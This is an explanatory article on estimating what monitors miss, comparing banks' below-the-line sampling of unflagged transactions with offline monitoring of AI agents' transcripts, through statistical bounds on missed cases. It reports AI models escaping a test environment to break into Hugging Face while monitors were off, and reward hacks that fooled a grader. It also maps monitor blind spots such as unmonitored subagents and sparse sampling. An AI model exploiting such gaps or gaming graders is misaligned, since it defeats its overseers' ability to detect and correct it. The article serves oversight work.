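# Sampling below the alert threshold to detect drift in deployed AI

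## Alerts, thresholds and the cases nobody reviews

Transaction monitoring is the automated screening of payments and accounts for signs of money laundering, fraud and other crime. International rules require banks to do it, and having a person check every payment would cost too much. Each bank therefore runs a monitor, a set of rules or a statistical model that scores activity, and its investigators review only activity that reaches an alert threshold. To estimate what the monitor misses, banks also review samples of activity that raised no alert, usually from just under the threshold. They call this below-the-line testing.

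Companies that build AI use a similar arrangement. They give internal work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A second AI model reads the records of that work and flags some of it for people to check. No person reads most of the rest, and the bankers' way of checking it may not work here.

### One payment and one agent session

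Suppose a small import firm, whose account normally takes in a few thousand dollars at a time, receives a $48,000 wire from abroad and sends nearly all of it on the next morning. The bank's monitor may be quite crude. US bank examiners work from a manual published by the FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators. Its chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes reports that list cash activity over $10,000, rules that add up smaller deposits over a couple of weeks, and adaptive systems that compare a customer with its own past and with similar customers.

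Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, put the general idea in two lines:

*F*(*x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*)

*s*(*x*) = 1 if *F*(*x*) ≥ *ε*, and 0 otherwise

Here *x* is what the bank knows about the transaction, *y* = 1 means the bank should report it, *F* is the score, *ε* is the alert threshold and *s* = 1 is an alert. Say the wire scores 0.07 and the threshold is 0.05. The monitor raises an alert and an investigator opens the customer's file. The payment may be large and unusual for an innocent reason, such as an inheritance, a gift or a property sale. If the investigator finds no such reason, the case goes to a decision maker, who either closes it or files a suspicious activity report (SAR).

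US banks must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect a link to crime. They have 30 days to file, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The filing period starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the monitor raises the alert. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Most alerts never reach that decision. Jensen and Iosifidis cite an older estimate that more than 98% of alerts can be false positives.

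If the wire scores 0.04 instead, it triggers no alert, so no investigator reviews it or decides whether it is harmless. FFIEC accepts that some illicit payments will go unreviewed, because no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to clear old test jobs off a computing cluster. The agent works for two hours, issues a few hundred commands and leaves a transcript. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how such a transcript is reviewed. A monitor, itself an AI model, reads the transcript and flags it if something looks suspicious. A human reviewer then judges whether the behaviour is concerning and decides what to do about it. This monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted, so a flag can limit the damage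 but cannot prevent the first command.

Flagged cases may be filtered again before a person sees them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a second stage that removes false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to its researchers. That figure comes from a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Nobody reviews a transcript that scores below the threshold, because it is never flagged.

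### What alert reviews can measure

In a hypothetical month, a bank handles a million transactions, of which 1,000 are bad, meaning that a competent investigator with the full facts would report them. The monitor flags 10,000 of the million.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 989,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

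Investigators work through the alerts, so the bank learns every number in the first row. It can then calculate the monitor's precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, which is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. In the second row the bank knows only the total of 990,000 unflagged transactions, not how many of them are bad.

Recall is the share of all bad cases that the monitor flags, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that are bad, here 800 out of 990,000, or about 0.08%.

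These figures describe the same monitor in the same month, but they leave very different impressions. More than 99.9% of what the monitor let through was harmless, yet it missed four in every five bad cases. Both can be true because only one transaction in a thousand at this bank is bad. A monitor that flagged nothing would therefore have a false omission rate of 0.1%, and this one lowered it only to 0.08%. A low false omission rate may reflect the honesty of the customers much more than the quality of the monitor.

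The relation between the two can be written down exactly. If the monitor flags a fraction *f* of cases with precision *p*, and the false omission rate is *q*, then

recall = *fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*)

With *f* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.02, a false omission rate of about 1 in 5,000 means that the monitor misses half the bad cases. To reach 90% recall, the rate has to fall to roughly 1 in 45,000. Establishing recall by sampling unflagged cases means looking for events about that rare, so sample size matters a great deal.

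Even careful alert reviews cannot show how many cases the system missed. If it had missed 10 cases instead of 800, recall would be 95% instead of 20%, but every alert, investigation and SAR would be the same.

The same gap exists in the data that researchers use to build better monitors. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study by Jullum and colleagues that used data from a Norwegian bank: 750 transactions that the bank had flagged and reported, 16,192 that it had flagged and dismissed, and another 16,192 that it had never flagged. The study treated the unflagged transactions as licit, which is reasonable for training a model, and including them did improve performance. If they were drawn at random from a bank like the invented one, only about 13 would be bad. But measuring recall on such data assumes that none of them are, so a monitor that ignored those 13 would be scored as correct.

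Another study in the same review, by Zhang and Trubey, used 6,113 alerts from a US institution, of which staff had reported 34. Jensen and Iosifidis set out two assumptions needed for a model trained only on flagged clients to find launderers among the unflagged. First, among clients who look alike in the data, those the old monitor flagged must be just as likely to be laundering as those it did not flag. Second, every kind of client who might be laundering must have had some chance of being flagged.

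A hard threshold breaks the second assumption if the new model works from the same data as the old monitor, because clients who score under the threshold had no chance of being flagged, and they are the clients in question. Randomly sampling unflagged cases repairs this by giving each one, however low its score, a known chance of selection, so every kind of case can at least receive a verdict.

AI companies also lack data on the cases their monitors don't flag, and have tried other ways to estimate what the monitors miss. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The objection seems right, because the comparison measures recall only on the easy cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on constructed transcripts of bad behaviour. These tests give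 a recall figure, but it applies to real misbehaviour only as far as the constructed transcripts resemble it.

### Three ways to miss a bad case

So far, every missed case has been one that the monitor scored too low. Banks know this problem from structuring, in which customers split cash into smaller deposits to avoid a rule that US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. The FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose structuring filter also triggers only above $10,000 in a day, so it misses people who deposit slightly less.

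AI monitors have blind spots of this kind too. Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during training on known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model a good score without doing the task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor reliably caught around 90% of them. In one hack it missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Cases like these belong in the second row of the table, and sampling unflagged cases can in principle find them.

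A bad case can also be missed because it never reached the monitor. Coverage is the share of activity that reaches the monitor, and unmonitored activity appears in neither row of the table. If another 1,000 bad transactions had gone through a channel that the invented bank does not monitor, its true recall would be 10%, but the table would be the same.

TD Bank is an extreme example. Prosecutors in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* found that the bank had deliberately left most check activity and all domestic automated clearing house payments (the electronic transfers behind most payrolls and bills) out of its monitoring system. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Sampling just below the alert threshold would have missed this money because those transactions never entered the system.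 FFIEC has examiners identify which customers, products and services a monitoring system includes, and that check would have caught the gap.

A high average coverage figure can be misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. Then, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues recount that the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. The unmonitored share of traffic was small, but it included the break-in, and there was no reason to expect bad cases to be evenly distributed. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements.

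The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found that it missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, though "most" doesn't specify how much is left out.

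Partial coverage can also be a deliberate choice to save resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal traffic in full and samples others at rates as low as 0.02%. The cyber incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a flawless monitor would catch one bad transcript in 500.

The remaining possibility is that the monitor correctly flagged a case and a reviewer dismissed it. In the Norwegian data, reviewers dismissed 88% of the flagged transactions after a brief inquiry. Some of those dismissals may well have been wrong, but the data cannot show how many, because the reviewer's verdict is also the label. A wrongly dismissed case appears in the table's flagged row under "harmless", which makes the monitor's precision look worse than it is. A sample of unflagged cases will never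 include it, so finding these errors requires someone to reopen closed alerts.

In an AI pipeline, the reviewer who dismisses a flag may be another program. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those pass the later filters and reach a person. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic concedes it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without checking the effect on recall.

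### Drift and silent failure

All of this describes a single month. Drift is a change over time in the activity, the agent, the monitor or the reviewers that alters how often bad cases occur or how often they go unnoticed.

If half of the 200 launderers the invented bank was catching learn about the cash rule and start making smaller deposits, investigators will confirm 100 bad cases the next month instead of 200. The count would also fall to 100 if those customers had given up crime. The difference shows only among the unflagged cases, which now contain 900 bad transactions instead of 800. This raises the false omission rate from 0.08% to 0.09%, and a sample has to distinguish those two rates to detect the drift.

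A silent failure is a fault in an agent or a monitor that produces no alert. For example, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block its models from helping anyone build biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging of their flags, ai.rud.is adds. The record therefore contained no flags for those eleven months, just as it would have if the classifiers had been running and nobody had misused the models. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found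 no concerning misuse in them.

In banks, the review of unflagged cases is meant to reveal drift and silent failure. Whether it can do the same for AI agents and their monitors depends partly on the sampling frame, the list of cases from which the reviewer draws. A sample from the stored transcripts might have exposed the contractor problem, but one from the classifiers' own log would have missed it entirely. Stored transcripts can also be incomplete. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' software environments had reset or runs had ended early.

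## How banks test below the line and reset their thresholds

When a bank reviews unflagged cases, it usually samples only from those that came close to triggering one particular rule, which banks call a scenario. *Evaluating and Improving Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2023), a paper from Oracle, which sells monitoring software, describes scenarios as simple if-else statements of the form "X > a and Y > b or Z > c". X, Y and Z are parameters, such as the cash a customer pays in over a month, and a, b and c are thresholds. A bank may run a few scenarios or several dozen. A below-the-line test checks whether one of those thresholds is too high.

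### The test and its companion

Staff first choose a scenario and a segment of customers, because a sum that is odd for a student may be routine for a restaurant. Govind Nair, in INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), points out that the meaning of an alert also depends on how common laundering is in the segment. If 1% of a segment are launderers and a rule classifies 99% of people correctly, half of its alerts are right. If only 0.1% are launderers, about one alert in eleven is right, so a threshold that suits one segment can be badly wrong for another.

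Staff then copy the rule, lower a threshold in the copy and run past transactions through it. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a white paper on German practice, describes how the bank subtracts an amount from the current threshold, identifies the extra alerts this produces, and has analysts check by hand whether any of them would have called for a suspicious activity report. If there are too many alerts to check, the bank can draw a random sample. The share of reviewed cases that merit a report is the yield, and a high yield is a reason to lower the threshold.

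Ideally the analysts would not know which side of the line a case came from. An analyst who knows that a case came from below the line can infer that the bank had not thought it worth an alert, and that calling it suspicious will create more work for the team. Deloitte recognizes this problem and wants an objective process so that the aim of keeping costs low does not influence the verdicts. But it doesn't propose hiding where the cases came from, and there seems to be no published account of banks doing so. A bank could do this easily by mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary alert queue, which would also hold cases from both sides of the line to the same standard.

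Even a blinded analyst may have no right answer to find. Deloitte compares the problem to sorting animals. A genetic test can settle whether a doubtful case is a cat or a dog, because the two don't interbreed, but a mule is part horse and part donkey. Many transactions are similarly hard to classify, and no test exists to settle what they are. The yield therefore measures what this bank's analysts would report, which may differ from what is criminal.

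The companion test, above the line, checks whether a threshold is too low. The bank considers a higher threshold and looks at the alerts that would disappear. This takes much less work than testing below the line, because investigators have already reviewed those alerts. If hardly any led to a report, the bank can raise the threshold and save work with little apparent downside. Deloitte warns that raising the threshold also increases the risk of missing suspicious activity, and that if the misses start to look systematic, regulators may judge the monitoring ineffective and impose fines.

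### One cash rule through a full cycle

Suppose the invented bank has a scenario for personal accounts that raises an alert when a customer's cash deposits in a calendar month total $20,000 or more. Over the past year, the scenario raised 1,200 alerts, and investigators filed reports on 60 of them, a yield of 5%.

In the test copy, staff lower the threshold to $15,000 and replay the year's transactions. The copy raises 2,400 extra alerts. Other scenarios had already flagged 400 of those cases, so staff set them aside, leaving 2,000 that nobody has reviewed. Staff draw 200 of these at random and mix them into the alert queue. Investigators decide that six merit a report.

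| Cash deposits in the month | Cases in the year | Reviewed | Merit a report | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 or more | 700 | 700 | 40 | 5.7% |
| $20,000 to $25,000 | 500 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% |
| $17,500 to $20,000 | 800 | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| $15,000 to $17,500 | 1,200 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |

Raising the threshold to $25,000 would save 500 reviews a year but lose 20 reports, so the bank decides against it. In the sample from below the line, five of the six reportable cases lie between $17,500 and $20,000. Scaled up, that band holds about 50 reportable cases a year and the one beneath it about 10. Both estimates are based on very few cases, so the margin of error is wide. If staff treated the whole sample as one band, its yield would be 3%, lower than the 4% just above the line, and a manager might reasonably leave the threshold alone.

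Whether to lower the threshold also depends on money. If reviewing an alert costs *k*, missing a reportable case costs *C*, and the yield in a band is *r*, then extending alerts to that band pays when

*rC* > *k*

If a review costs $100, finding one reportable case between $17,500 and $20,000 takes 16 reviews and costs $1,600. In the band below, it takes 120 reviews and costs $12,000. A bank that sets its threshold at $17,500 is therefore acting as if a missed case costs between $1,600 and $12,000. Deloitte regards this cost, *C*, as the hardest quantity to determine, because there is no fixed scale of fines for missed cases. It describes the resulting decisions as usually "rather subjective and informal".

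The new threshold would bring 800 more alerts a year. FFIEC has examiners check that a bank does not set its alert volume solely to match existing staffing. US authorities penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 for setting its alert volume that way.

The compliance officer approves the $17,500 threshold, and staff record the evidence and reasons. The bank then changes the live rule and checks that it fires as intended. If nothing else changes, the bank should see 2,000 alerts and about 110 reports over the next year.

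Instead, the new threshold brings 1,900 alerts and 75 reports. The bank may have overestimated the yield from its sample, the investigators may have become stricter, or customers may have found out about the new threshold. So the bank tests below the line again, reviewing another 120 cases between $15,000 and $17,500. This time seven merit a report, compared with one the year before. This suggests that customers are moving under the new threshold, but the bank needs a statistical rule to decide how big a difference should prompt another change.

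A more serious limit, even if the bank repeats the test, is that it misses bad cases outside the band it samples. Suppose the year also includes 300,000 customer-months with some cash deposits, but less than $15,000. If only one in 2,000 of them is bad, there are 150 bad cases, more than twice the estimated 60 in the band that the bank first tested. None of the 150 can enter the sample. The 3% yield is therefore not the false omission rate, and the bank cannot use it to calculate recall. A below-the-line test can show fairly well where to set one threshold, but it is weak evidence of how much the whole monitor misses.

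### What supervisors ask for

The official texts require less than this, and some of their requirements are different. FFIEC expects management to document its thresholds, be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and review and test them periodically. The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes, and someone independent should validate that the system detects potentially suspicious activity. FFIEC's manual doesn't require banks to sample below the threshold, and it doesn't specify a sample size or how often to test.

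Examiners run their own test, which is better than the banks' version in one respect because it can include accounts that are any distance below a threshold. Under the FFIEC procedures, examiners pick customer accounts, read two to three months of statements covering the whole relationship, and note anything unusual. They then check whether the bank's monitor caught it. An examiner might therefore find the customer who deposits $9,000 a month.

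But examiners choose the accounts by judgement, guided by risk assessments, earlier findings and lists of large cash transactions. This method is sensible for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, draws this distinction in its handbook for examiners. A superseded edition of the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* stated explicitly that examiners do not use a sample chosen by judgement to draw conclusions about a larger population.

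The current edition of the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* includes tables of confidence bounds and instructions for generating random numbers in Excel. According to the OCC's summary of that edition (2020), examiners can look up the sample size they need and an upper limit on the error rate. A bank could use the same tables for its unflagged cases, though the booklet is for examiners and does not require banks to do so.

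New York's Part 504 goes further than the federal manual because it is a binding regulation. In the March 2024 text that Justia publishes, an institution must, where applicable, test its monitoring program end to end before and after putting it into use. The tests cover data mapping, transaction coding, scenario logic and program output. The institution must also document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep analysing whether they are still relevant. Here too, the regulator lets the institution choose the method.

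Part 504 also requires an institution to identify every source of relevant data and to confirm that complete data reaches the monitor. These requirements address gaps in coverage, like those in TD Bank's monitoring, which below-the-line tests don't detect.

According to Deloitte, German rules require banks to have a system that scans every transaction and covers all the laundering patterns published by the country's Financial Intelligence Unit. Banks must document how they set their thresholds so that an auditor can follow the reasoning. Regulators must also be able to understand how the system works, which Deloitte gives as one reason few German banks use machine learning to set thresholds.

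These texts don't specify the sample from just under the line, the size of the step, the yield that justifies a change or the yearly cycle. These customs come from consultants, software vendors and the banks themselves. Deloitte describes a yearly cycle as usual. Banks also run extra reviews when their policy or risk appetite changes.

Two recent changes in the US make a bank's own testing more important. The first concerns records. The FFIEC manual still calls for banks to document why they decided not to file a report, but it refers examiners to newer official answers to banks' questions. Under one of these answers, quoted in Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*, banks have no such obligation. A bank that wants to compare this year's yield with last year's should still record the reasons, because without them nobody can later tell whether an investigator dismissed a sampled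 case carefully or hastily.

The other change affects banks with up to $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that since February 2026, examiners at these banks have been able to rely more on independent testing they find satisfactory. This avoids duplicated work, but if examiners sample fewer accounts themselves, it may remove the one routine check that reaches far below the thresholds.

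### The April 2026 guidance on models

In 2011, US supervisors issued separate guidance on how banks should manage statistical models, in a letter known as SR 11-7. A 2021 statement explained how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced both with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

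The agencies kept outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. A bank that applies it to its whole monitor therefore has to review some unflagged cases too. If output and outcomes keep diverging by more than the bank's own limits allow, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies also kept ongoing monitoring, which looks for drift by checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change.

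SR 26-2 may not cover the most common kind of monitor, though. The Federal Reserve text defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind "their design or use". The $20,000 cash rule looks exempt, although statistical theory arguably lies behind its use if a bank sampled deposits and compared yields before lowering the threshold to $17,500. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes from 2011. The change may matter less for thresholds than it seems, because FFIEC asks for periodic testing and independent validation of automated monitoring, including rule-based systems.

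The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. Davis Polk, another law firm, calls this remaining power a backstop. It adds that many in the field had found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to score transactions or dismiss alerts has only a general instruction to choose controls through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers will have to sort out many of their AI concerns themselves.

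The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

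The OCC has since filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published in November. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It suggests classifying systems by what could go wrong rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This seems a better basis for deciding what to test than the definition in SR 26-2, which would leave out many simple rules even when much depends on them.

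Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework, under which performance monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank could monitor for such events by sampling an agent's unflagged actions, but the framework sets no expectations for banks.

### What practitioners object to

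Practitioners have criticised the near-line test in some detail. Much of the criticism comes from firms that sell alternatives, including Oracle, but most of it is sound.

Oracle criticizes banks for tuning each scenario separately, comparing this to judging a team by studying its players one by one. Two scenarios may flag largely the same customers while another pattern escapes every scenario, and separate tests would reveal neither the overlap nor the gap. Deloitte similarly notes that changing one rule can affect how well another rule works when both target the same kind of laundering.

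The problem can arise inside a single rule too. Say an alert requires both $20,000 in cash and at least five deposits. A customer who brings in $19,000 over four deposits falls just short of both thresholds, so lowering only one will not flag that customer. Still, changing one threshold at a time lets staff tell which change produced which result. A bank could keep that benefit and also check, as in the worked example, which of the new alerts other scenarios had already raised.

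Another criticism concerns the size of the step, which Oracle says banks set arbitrarily at $5,000 or $10,000. Deloitte describes the step as the product of a statistical model, so practice presumably varies. Step size can affect whether a bank changes its threshold. For the cash rule, the bank saw the cluster of reportable cases only after splitting a $5,000 band in two, and it might otherwise have left the threshold alone.

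Old data is a harder problem. Oracle reports that banks typically tune on 12 to 18 months of history, in which nearly all the customers are law-abiding. It likens this to judging the financial system's strength in 2008 on data from the boom years. The labels are also unreliable. A rule about fast-moving funds may get credit for a report that investigators filed because of bad press about the customer. If so, the rule's yield partly reflects press coverage, and moving the threshold will not have the expected effect.

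Automation could build in such errors. Deloitte proposes training a model on investigators' past decisions so that it suppresses the kinds of alerts they routinely close without opening a case. The model would also use the time an investigator spends on an alert as a clue to the risk. This would save a lot of work, but a tired investigator also closes alerts quickly, and the model would learn to repeat the resulting mistakes. Nobody would review the suppressed alerts, so the bank would need to add them to its sampling frame.

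Perhaps the most damaging criticism is Oracle's finding that several institutions look above the line first and skip the test below it if the alerts near the threshold have been unproductive. This assumes that suspicious cases become steadily rarer as the amounts fall. But with structuring, the cases just below a threshold can be worse than those just above, as they were in the cash example. The shortcut also fails for scenarios aimed at rare crimes such as terrorist financing or wildlife trafficking, where alerts may seldom be productive anyway. Oracle concedes that testing below the line for every scenario would cost too much.

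Oracle's own answer is to train an AI agent to act as a money launderer. Through reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to move money through a copy of the bank's monitoring system without triggering alerts. The bank then closes the gaps that the agent finds. This method tests the scenarios together and does not depend on past customers having misbehaved. It can prove that a route is open, but the bank still needs a sample of real cases to find out how many customers use it.

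The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, also objected to what supervisors expect in a statement on monitoring for suspicious activity, and INFORMS reports two of the difficulties it raised. Banks have to show that they are covering ever more warning signs across all customers and products, even when their own data shows that automated monitoring for those signs leads to almost no escalations. They also face pressure to report every case in which a warning sign appeared and they could not fully verify that the payments were legitimate.

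In the INFORMS article, Nair replies that each bank should write down a "Theory of Financial Crime" that lists the risks it expects and the controls that address them, with probabilities attached. Each investigated alert then counts as evidence for or against the theory. A bank could justify dropping an unproductive warning sign, and could decline to report a case whose probability of being suspicious fell below a stated level.

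Stating a probability helps counter the pressure to report everything, because it gives a supervisor something definite to dispute. It works less well for coverage, because Nair's evidence comes only from alerts and cases. A warning sign with few escalations may be useless, or its threshold may be so high that the bad cases fall below it. The bank can find out which only by including cases from far below the threshold.

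## What a sample of unflagged cases can establish

To estimate how much a monitor misses overall, reviewers have to sample at random from all the unflagged cases, not just those near the threshold. Such a sample can support firm conclusions, but when bad cases are rare, reviewers have to read far more cases than they might expect.

Suppose an AI company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a month. The monitor flags 2,000, and investigators confirm that 400 of those are bad. Staff then read a random sample of 3,000 of the other 998,000 sessions and find nothing wrong. The monitor may still have missed about 1,000 bad sessions, more than twice as many as it caught.

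### No finds in 3,000 sessions

Let *q* be the false omission rate. One random unflagged session is good with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *q* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers find no bad sessions in a random sample of n unflagged sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad sessions among unflagged ones is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. With 3,000 clean reviews, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one bad session more than 95% of the time.

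A rate of 0.1% among 998,000 sessions is 998 misses. Recall could then be as low as

400 / (400 + 998) = 29%

The sample does rule out very low recall. If recall were 10%, the unflagged sessions would include 3,600 bad ones, and about 11 of them should have turned up in the sample. But recalls of 30% and 99% are both still plausible.

If the reviewers had instead found three bad sessions, the best estimate of the false omission rate would be 0.1%, or 998 misses. Here are three ways to put a 95% interval around it:

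| Method | False omission rate | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | −0.01% to 0.21% | below 0 to 2,100 | 16% to over 100% |
| Wilson | 0.03% to 0.29% | 340 to 2,900 | 12% to 54% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.02% to 0.29% | 210 to 2,900 | 12% to 66% |

The first method, which most people learn at school, fails here because it treats the error as symmetrical even though the rate cannot go below zero. Wilson's method includes every rate for which three finds would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the expected number. The exact method uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are somewhat wider than necessary.

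The best estimate can mislead badly on its own. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes a document search that retrieved 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 others among 100,000, so its true recall was 25%. With samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimated recall averaged 31%. About one in 20 samples of the unretrieved documents would contain none of the missed ones, making the estimate exactly 100%.

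Webber points out that this creates a perverse incentive. A team that evaluates its own search and reports only the best estimate does better with a smaller sample, because it is less likely to find a miss. So would a company that tested its own monitor and reported only that its reviewers had found nothing. Reporting the upper limit removes the incentive, since 100 reviews that find nothing are still consistent with a miss rate of 3%, or about 30,000 misses.

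### The price of showing 90% recall

If the monitor caught 400 bad sessions and its recall is at least 90%, it missed no more than 44. That is a false omission rate of about 1 in 22,500, so by the rule of three the company needs about 67,000 clean reviews. The number falls to about 64,000 if the calculation accounts for reviewers never drawing the same session twice.

Even a monitor with a true recall of 95% would probably fail this test. If it missed 21 cases, a sample of 67,000 would include at least one of them about three times in four. Finding one miss raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the company can then claim recall of only 85%. To have a good chance of passing, the company needs to plan for an even larger sample.

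A cleverer choice of sessions helps less than one might hope. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a lower limit on the number of reviews. Take a procedure that must rule out *m* or more misses among *N*₀ unflagged cases. It may wrongly give the all-clear with probability at most *δ*, and may fail to give it with probability at most *β* when there are no misses. On average, when there are no misses, it must review at least

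(1 − *β* − *δ*) *N*₀ / *m*

unflagged cases. With 5% for each error and *m* = 45, that is about 20,000 sessions. The limit holds even if reviewers choose each session in the light of what they have already read, and even if they also read every alert. A plain random sample needs about three times as many, so there is some room for improvement, but nobody can get a guarantee of this kind from a few hundred reviews.

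Suppose the reviewers read only a few thousand of the 998,000 sessions and find nothing bad. If 45 bad sessions were then scattered at random among the 998,000, they would probably all fall outside what the reviewers had read. The reviewers would have seen the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, but it would be wrong.

The numbers are so large because the cases being sought are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Readers check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, which implies that at least 4,983 of the selected sentences are relevant. They check 300 of the rest and find none, which implies that at most 853 of those are relevant. Recall is therefore at least 85%, with 95% confidence, after only 800 readings. But about one sentence in 20 in that collection is relevant, whereas the AI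 company is looking for something that occurs in closer to one session in 2,000.

If nobody has read all the alerts, the company can sample the flagged sessions too, and use a lower limit on the number of bad ones in place of the confirmed 400. Each of the two limits then has to be stricter, because either could be wrong.

The guarantee depends on fixing the threshold and the sampling plan before anyone looks at the results. If staff find two bad sessions, lower the threshold enough to catch both and then count the sample as clean, they have proved nothing about the new threshold and need a fresh sample. Likewise, the bank that moved its cash threshold to $17,500 after seeing where the bad cases lay cannot use those same cases to show how well the new threshold works. Staff also cannot keep adding reviews until the result looks good, unless they chose in advance a method designed for that.

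A practical alternative is to sample from all million sessions, both flagged and unflagged. This wastes only 0.2% of the reviews in this example, because the monitor flags so few sessions. The same reviews can test several candidate monitors, provided staff list the candidates beforehand. Each bound must hold with higher confidence as the number of candidates grows, but testing ten takes only about 1.8 times as many reviews as testing one.

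### The same test in legal review

Lawyers have used this estimator for years. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software selects the documents likely to be relevant, and reviewers then sample the discarded pile. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in that pile "elusion", which is the same as the false omission rate.

Document reviewers have made a mistake that AI companies could easily repeat. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a 2% margin of error with 95% confidence. But 2% of 998,000 sessions is about 20,000, fifty times as many as the monitor caught. If a sample of 2,399 contains no bad cases, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of 0.125% on the rate of missed cases. Even then, the monitor's recall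 could be as low as 24%.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall. It objects in particular to choosing a sample size from a margin of error, because this suggests that the margin applies to recall. The objection is right, because a margin of two points on the false omission rate can correspond to a margin of nearly a hundred points on recall.

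### Near the line and far from it

Reviewers would like to spend their time where bad sessions are most likely. Stratified sampling allows this. Staff divide the unflagged sessions into groups, or strata, by the monitor's score, and sample some groups more heavily than others. Suppose they divide the 3,000 reviews like this:

| Monitor's score | Sessions | Reviewed | Bad | Weight | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
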